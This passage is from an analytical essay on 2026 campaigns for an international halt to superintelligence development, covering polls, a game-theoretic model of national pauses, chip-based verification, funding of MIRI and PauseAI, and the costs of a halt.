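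Support for a ban is much higher when the question has no middle option. Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar plan, and more than two thirds agreed with it, Common Dreams reported. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters in an October survey opposed companies building superintelligent AI. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The survey covered 2,000 adults, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), but the institute, which commissioned it, campaigns for a prohibition. When the AI Policy Institute (2026) offered 1,007 likely voters a choice between a ban, almost no regulation, and measures to make AI safe as companies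 deploy it, most chose the safety measures.

These answers fit together if people dislike superintelligence but would accept it under strict rules. If so, public opinion supports an off-switch or Amodei's pacing more than it supports a halt. Voters are also divided on international coordination. In May, Fox News (2026) asked whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI or act independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, while six in ten Republicans wanted the country to act alone.

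The polls also don't show how far people would act on their views. On 14 November about 150 protesters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters to ask for a treaty between the United States and China, according to Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»*. The organisers had announced rallies in about 20 cities. A politician could reasonably conclude that most voters agree with the protesters but that few will punish her for ignoring them.

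### Did campaigners change minds, or did events?

A larger campaign might make a halt more likely if campaigners caused the change in 2026, but if better models and the Hugging Face attack caused it, campaigners may mostly have to wait for the next shock. The cause seems to differ for company heads, legislators and the public.

Amodei attributes his change of position to events. In June, a month before the attack, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already pointed to new evidence of danger, above all from Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Anthropic asked for an option to pause in the same month. More capable models therefore seem to have influenced him first, and the attack may then have led him from supporting the option to calling for its use. His account isn't decisive, since the head of an AI company has little reason to credit people who want to shut it down. He may also have learned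 what to look for from years of warnings.

Public opinion changed less than the headlines suggest. In 2023 about 60% of Americans already supported the six-month pause. An Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026 found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The AP-NORC figure of 64% came after the attack. The two figures come from different pollsters, so the drop may mean nothing, but they give no sign that the attack alarmed many people who weren't worried before. Gallup (2026), which has asked the same question for several years, found that the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Campaigners were active throughout, so their work alone can't easily explain both the fall and the rise.

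There is stronger evidence that campaigners influenced legislators. Sanders hosted a forum on the "existential threat of AI" on 30 April, more than two months before the attack, and cited experts' warnings at length. He complained that the Senate had not seriously discussed the subject. Many British parliamentarians had also signed ControlAI's statement by early May. Campaigners can make their case to legislators in person, but most of the public never meets them. Even a fairly successful documentary about AI risk sold only about 80,000 tickets in its first ten days, MIRI reported.

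Campaigners may also have influenced which proposals were available once events had alarmed people. The ban in the Sanders bill is much closer to the 2025 statement than to anything the companies suggested. Such influence would fit Kingdon's account of policy windows, in which politicians act when a shock occurs and consider proposals shaped by earlier work.

Researchers could test these explanations with weekly polls that put the same question to the same people. If the attack changed minds, worry should have jumped across the country in late July, even among people who had never heard of MIRI or PauseAI. If campaigners changed minds, worry should have risen first where they were active, such as in towns whose cinemas showed the documentary, and kept rising in months without an incident. Researchers could also compare countries that had the same news about Hugging Face but different amounts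 of campaigning. Dated records of briefings would show which legislators had accepted the argument before July.

### When a halt would serve a country's interests

Roussel and colleagues built a model to challenge an assumption sceptics often make, that a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Pausing is safe but slower. A state that races is more likely to get there first, but if it does, it has a 15% chance of losing control. A safe victory is worth 1. Losing to a rival that wins safely is worth between 0 and 1, depending on how much of the benefit the winner keeps. A loss of control harms both states equally, and that harm can be greater than 1.

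Suppose two equally capable states are competing, the winner takes everything, and the more capable competitor usually wins. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, so pausing is worth 0.5 to each. A state that secretly races while the other pauses raises its chance to 82%, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control. If losing control is as bad as winning is good, racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.57, so the state breaks the pause. If losing control is three times as bad, racing is worth only 0.33, so the state does better by keeping to the agreement.

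A state has less reason to stop when its rival is already racing, because stopping gives up most of its chance of victory but removes only part of the danger. The losses below follow from the paper's formulas for two equal states and are multiples of the value of a safe victory.

| Assumptions | Cost above which a joint pause can hold | Cost above which a state would stop alone |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, result fairly predictable | 1.6 | 8.9 |
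| Winner takes everything, result less predictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser still gets 30% of the benefit, result fairly predictable | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Both states race below the first figure, and both pause above the second even without an agreement. Between the two, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause and race if it doesn't, so diplomacy and inspections can decide the outcome. Roussel and colleagues also assumed the 15%, which they based on surveys of AI researchers. If leaders thought that racing carried a 90% risk, neither state would want to break a joint pause, however little its leaders minded the catastrophe, because a state that won by racing would so rarely avoid it.

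The model gives a different result when one state is far ahead. If the leader has a 95% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, it can pause however harmful a catastrophe would be, while the state behind keeps racing unless the harm is above 3.9 on the model's scale. In November 2026 the two sides seemed to have the opposite preferences. Trump, whose country most observers consider ahead, rejected restraint, and the president of the country behind asked for coordination. Trump may think the American lead is too small to risk, or he may not believe that losing control of AI would be very harmful. His description of AI as almost completely good supports the second explanation, and campaigners have a better chance of changing that belief than of changing the size of the lead.

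In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a paper from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders increasingly see the danger as serious, citing the letters, polls and safety institutes. But they say in their summary that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect more gain than loss from racing, and that the model doesn't predict a pause. The paper had not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute.

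Two simplifications make the result less useful for judging MIRI's demand. In the model, somebody still builds a safe superintelligence after both states pause, so pausing only delays the technology. A halt lasting decades would require them to give up much more. The model also omits the option of continuing development with more safety work, which Roussel and colleagues suggest adding. Amodei proposes roughly this, and a government that could choose it might never consider a full stop.

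### Could governments check?

Even two governments that wanted to stop might not manage it. The security researcher Muhammad Amir argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that a pause fails as soon as one side suspects the other of cheating. Inspectors can count the centrifuges in a nuclear plant, but AI depends on data, algorithms, chips and skilled people spread across the world economy. Within a year of the United States restricting sales of advanced chips to China, the Chinese firm SMIC was making chips of the kind the rules were meant to block. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June 2026, it noted that people could already reproduce the flagged vulnerability with rival systems.

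Amir expects states to adopt only restraints that benefit them whatever their rivals do, such as keeping humans in charge of lethal force and opening an emergency line. Trump and Xi have agreed to versions of both, but to nothing that would slow either country down, so the record fits his argument well so far.

His evidence about chips is weaker. American controls failed to stop a country that wanted to evade them, whereas a halt would begin with both governments wanting it to work. Training a frontier model also takes an enormous amount of hardware from a handful of suppliers. The treaty that MIRI's researchers drafted relies on this, and so does a proposal that more than two dozen academics published in October 2026. The academics want manufacturers to stop making chips that can train frontier models and to produce "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are practically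 useless for training new ones. Two of them explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the pause would last perhaps ten years. People could go on using today's AI, which should make the proposal easier to accept. But the chips that companies already own would remain, as would the knowledge of how to use them more efficiently. Verification therefore looks difficult and likely to get harder each year, but not impossible.

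Few forecasts of a halt have been published, and the AI Futures Project estimates the chance of something like its own plan, which allows much more development than a halt would. For a halt to happen, the American government must seek one in time, China must agree, and the two must settle on terms that hold. The events of 2026 suggest that the first step is now the hardest. If campaigners tripled the probability of that step and the probabilities of the other two stayed the same, the chance of a halt would triple.

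Trump's term runs until January 2029, just after the date by which Kokotajlo expects AI to have fully automated AI research. If he is right, campaigners would have to persuade Trump rather than wait for his successor.

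## What the campaign costs and what else could be done

A campaign for a halt uses money, skilled people, meetings with officials and public attention that could go to something else. The value of the best alternative use is the campaign's opportunity cost. Since governments will probably refuse a halt, this opportunity cost could exceed the campaign's expected benefit even if the campaign does no harm.

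### Money

In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching funds, bringing the total to 57% of the target. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together, these two gifts were nearly four times what the fundraiser had raised.

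MIRI expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, and had roughly seven full-time communications staff, including Soares and Yudkowsky. MIRI's *Financial Statements* show that spending on outreach rose from $1.8 million in 2024 to $3.8 million in 2025, while spending on research fell from $3.2 million to $1.8 million. Little of that research was on alignment, because the category includes most of MIRI's governance work. But 2025 was an unusual year because MIRI was promoting a book, and it spent $350,000 on advertising, compared with $250 the year before.

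PauseAI is much poorer. In mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes wrote that it had spent less than $600,000 since 2023 and had enough money to last until October. They thought $300,000 a year would keep it running, about $1 million would let it expand into Asia, and $3.5 million would also pay for advertising campaigns. The British branch cost about £100,000 a year, according to its director, Joseph Miller. In November 2026 Gates argued in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups were still badly underfunded and needed money within weeks. Gates had founded such a group, and most of the groups in the article wrote their own descriptions, so donors would need to check the claims.

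Technical work receives far more money. Moskovitz has long been the main donor to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and bringing new people into the field. Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That sum would cover MIRI's budget for twenty years. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also runs a programme that has raised £27 million for alignment research.

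The comparison is rough because Coefficient Giving's figures include security and training, and grantees may spend the money over several years. The figures also leave out other funders and the AI companies' own research. Manifund (2026), a platform for charitable funding, found that Coefficient Giving's public database showed less money for 2025 than its announcement did. But even if only a quarter of the $1 billion paid for technical research, MIRI's whole budget would be about 3% of that $250 million.

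Moving the campaign's money into research would therefore make little difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers have a 5% chance of solving alignment in time, that another $1 billion a year would raise this to 8%, and that a halt would give them enough time to raise it to 40%. If every dollar helps equally, MIRI's $8 million would add 0.024 percentage points as research funding. The campaign would do as much good if it raised the chance of a halt by 0.07 percentage points, or about one in 1,500. A sceptic could doubt that it achieves even that. But the same low threshold applies to any other cheap campaign, including one for a modest law, so the calculation gives donors a reason to fund policy work but doesn't show which policy they should support.

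Donors can also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the committee received no new donations in the quarter before the midterms, and that committees supporting AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. MIRI can't take part because American law forbids charities to back candidates. A donor who thinks politicians' incentives are the main obstacle may achieve more by funding an election campaign than by funding another book.

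### People, and the case for research

Skilled people are scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that a shortage of staff time is the main limit on its own grants.

Campaigns don't always take people away from research, though. One software developer who quit his job to volunteer for PauseAI said he could not have worked in AI safety. A founding director of PauseAI Australia is a maths teacher who said he had no technical skills. Their campaigning takes almost nothing away from alignment research. Fournes, by contrast, had worked in deep learning for about ten years before he volunteered for PauseAI for two years. Yudkowsky and Soares are the most obvious loss to research, but they had already lost hope in their own research programme, so by their own estimate they gave up little.

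Lisa Thiergart, who dissented from the 2024 strategy, thought MIRI as a whole was giving up more than that. She agreed that public messaging could help in the short term but wanted MIRI to hire more people to run experiments. She wanted it to go beyond its old programme, with research that would help regulators write safety standards and measure whether companies met them, and technical arguments that could persuade government scientists and decision-makers at AI companies. She thought the lack of such arguments mattered more than the lack of philosophical ones aimed at the public.

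Events have partly supported Thiergart. The American state laws passed since 2024 fall well short of the substantial regulation she doubted would come soon. The head of Anthropic changed his position after seeing evidence from his own company's models, and that kind of evidence is closer to what she wanted than to a popular book. But Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause, so persuading a company may not be enough without a law that makes it keep its promises. MIRI has done some of the work she asked for. Its governance team studies how inspectors could verify an agreement, and a United Nations advisory board invited one of its researchers to speak on the subject.

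The commenter who pointed out how few people had tried original approaches to alignment also thought researchers might solve the technical problem within ten years, or at least clear up much of the confusion. The commenter argued that conceptual progress often looks like someone doing something strange until it suddenly makes sense to everyone else, and gave Einstein, Newton and Darwin as examples. The commenter wanted more people to develop their own approaches, and worried that the move towards policy and established research programmes would leave such people without support.

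The examples show that breakthroughs can be sudden, but they all come from scientists who succeeded and had no deadline. Still, the proposal is cheap. If only ten to twenty people have tried original approaches, paying twenty more people $200,000 a year each would at least double the number for $4 million a year, less than half a per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year. Funders could do this without taking anything from MIRI's campaign, though finding the twenty people would be harder than paying them.

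MIRI replies that research needs time and that only governments can provide enough of it. Bourgon wrote that MIRI had become more pessimistic about technical work succeeding unless policy gave the field more time. This argument is strong if alignment will take decades. It is much less decisive if alignment might take ten years, as the commenter thought, because the median forecast among MIRI's researchers in 2023 was that the field had nine. The argument also implies that a halt is useful only if somebody solves alignment in the extra time or finds a way to make people who can.

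Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to make people smarter first, so readers asked why MIRI didn't pay for that. One claimed that scientists already know of enough genetic variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points. Another thought that gene editing for intelligence would not be feasible for decades, because thousands of genes each have a tiny effect. This reader also thought that selecting embryos would take decades or generations. Even if the first reader is right, an embryo edited tomorrow would need more than twenty years to become a researcher. This alternative would come too late without a long halt to AI development or much slower progress than MIRI expects.

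MIRI's change of direction may also have discouraged people from doing alignment research. One reader thought it had severely demoralised many young people who might have gone into the field. Another replied that an organisation should do what it thinks will work, and shouldn't pretend to believe in a plan to get others to try it. The reply is right about honesty, but if MIRI is too pessimistic, the field may have lost some of those people for no good reason.

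### Officials' time and public attention

Legislators have little time for AI, and a meeting about extinction could take the place of one about a proposal more likely to pass. So far, though, the campaign seems to have led to more meetings. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Yudkowsky and Soares's book with convincing Representative Greg Casar of the danger before Casar helped write the bill to ban superintelligence. Mowshowitz also quotes Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. After the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, a meeting Soares had planned with one representative grew to include about six, who asked questions such as how much time was left.

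Access to the White House is much harder to win. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought anyone in the field with contacts there might have far more influence than a social movement. The commenter pointed out that the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models in June 2026 although no visible public movement had asked for this. Fournes replied that one president can reverse another's overnight decision just as quickly, and that AI companies already spend far more than campaigners on influencing the people at the top. Private contacts may be enough to win an emergency order, but a halt that has to outlast several presidents will also need public support.

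Incidents can bring public attention back after it fades, so campaigners don't have a fixed supply of it to use up. Mowshowitz reports that after Coxon resigned, the pollster David Shor found AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. AI still ranked 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime.

Opportunities to pass a law are rarer. An incident might alarm Congress enough to pass one AI law. If campaigners persuade its members to pass a halt and the president vetoes it, they may lose a weaker law he would have signed. Campaigners can reduce this risk by agreeing on a fallback beforehand, as MIRI has done with the off-switch, but they would also have to offer it while Congress was still interested.

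### Do the campaigns compete?

Da Rui and Fournes say PauseAI could fail by "crowding out" other work, meaning it might absorb money or attention that would do more good elsewhere. They admit this is hard to observe, and say they would shrink PauseAI or merge it with another group if necessary. They hope PauseAI and other groups will help one another instead. The movement strategist Bill Moyer thought a successful movement needs ordinary citizens, organisers, reformers who work inside institutions, and rebels who force an issue onto the agenda. PauseAI sees itself as the organiser, and MIRI and ControlAI as reformers. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that these roles are only a rule of thumb, but they help explain how groups with different methods could make one another's work easier.

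PauseAI's German branch works closely with ControlAI and attended an event with it at the German parliament. The CeSIA commenter said PauseAI had publicly challenged a well-known French sceptic of AI risk, which a group like CeSIA would have found difficult. Some groups that want a pause also work on narrower laws. By late 2024 PauseAI US, which is separate from the international organisation, was helping to develop a ballot measure based on California's SB 1047. The measure would have introduced strict liability, under which a company must pay for harm even if nobody can prove it was careless.

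Campaigners such as ControlAI have also attacked smaller measures, including responsible scaling policies and a domestic ban on new data centres. The scaling policies were voluntary, and ControlAI thought companies would evade the ban, so neither case shows that it would oppose a useful law. But its attack on the scaling policies forced people who shared its fears to spend time defending themselves.

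Personal conflicts can also make cooperation difficult. In the discussion of PauseAI's appeal, one critic accused Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, of unfair personal attacks on him and others in the field. He said these made it hard to work with her group, and that he would never give it money while she was there. A PauseAI US employee defended her for telling people that it is wrong to work at AI companies. Another reader, who liked much of her writing, was considering a donation.

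Elmore (2024) told potential donors in *AMA* that PauseAI US had received nothing in the SFF's main grant round in 2024. This was probably not because the fund dislikes campaigns for a halt in general, since it had given the group smaller grants before and offered MIRI $1.6 million in 2025.

Some donors may care more about where a campaign operates than about its tactics. One reader thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available but had not donated, mainly because the organisation didn't operate in the United States or China. The reader guessed that a treaty was three times as likely if it began with American policymakers rather than Australian ones. An Australian organiser answered that he couldn't lobby Washington himself. Both positions make sense, because donors can choose which country's campaign to fund, while most volunteers can influence only their own government.

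### What a halt would cost if the danger is overstated

If MIRI is wrong about the danger, a successful campaign could do far more harm than a failed one, because a halt would needlessly delay medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth. For example, if AI would have raised the world's economic growth from 2% to 4% a year, a 20-year halt would leave the world about a third poorer than it would have been without one. Some of AI's benefits would continue, because the treaty that MIRI's researchers drafted would still let people use existing AI systems.

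MIRI replies that it wants humanity to have these benefits later, once people know how to build superintelligence safely. It expects a safe transition to bring "unprecedented levels of prosperity". It also mentions Soares's suggestion that smarter humans could achieve many of the near-term benefits in the meantime. This answer works well for future generations, who would lose little if superintelligence arrived in 2060 instead of 2035, but it doesn't help someone who dies in 2045 of a disease that AI would have cured.

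A rough calculation shows how large the danger must be to justify that loss. About 60 million people die each year, or 1.2 billion over 20 years. Suppose a safe superintelligence would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, so that 120 million people die because of the delay. Extinction would kill about eight billion people. The halt would then prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points. If superintelligence would have prevented half of the deaths, the halt would have to reduce the risk by more than 7.5 points. Anyone who shares MIRI's forecast would support the halt in both cases, while someone who puts the total risk at 1% would oppose it in both. Counting future generations would make a halt easier to justify, because extinction would prevent all of their lives while a delay would not.

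A halt would also concentrate power in the governments that monitored chips and researchers. If the danger turned out to be small, people would have given up privacy and freedom of research for little in return, and the officials in charge might want to keep their authority. But AI can concentrate power without a halt too, because if alignment is easier than MIRI thinks, whoever builds the first superintelligence may be able to control it and could use it to dominate everyone else. A halt would prevent that while it lasted, so it could be useful even if MIRI were wrong about alignment.

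Governments could lift a halt if they learned that the danger was small, whereas nobody could reverse extinction. But learning this might take decades, because the draft treaty would ban the large training runs and much of the research that could show whether more capable systems were safe. If MIRI had overestimated the danger, the off-switch would do much less harm than a halt. Governments would still have to pay for monitoring and guard against its abuse, but companies could go on developing AI, and people would keep the benefits unless a government used the switch.
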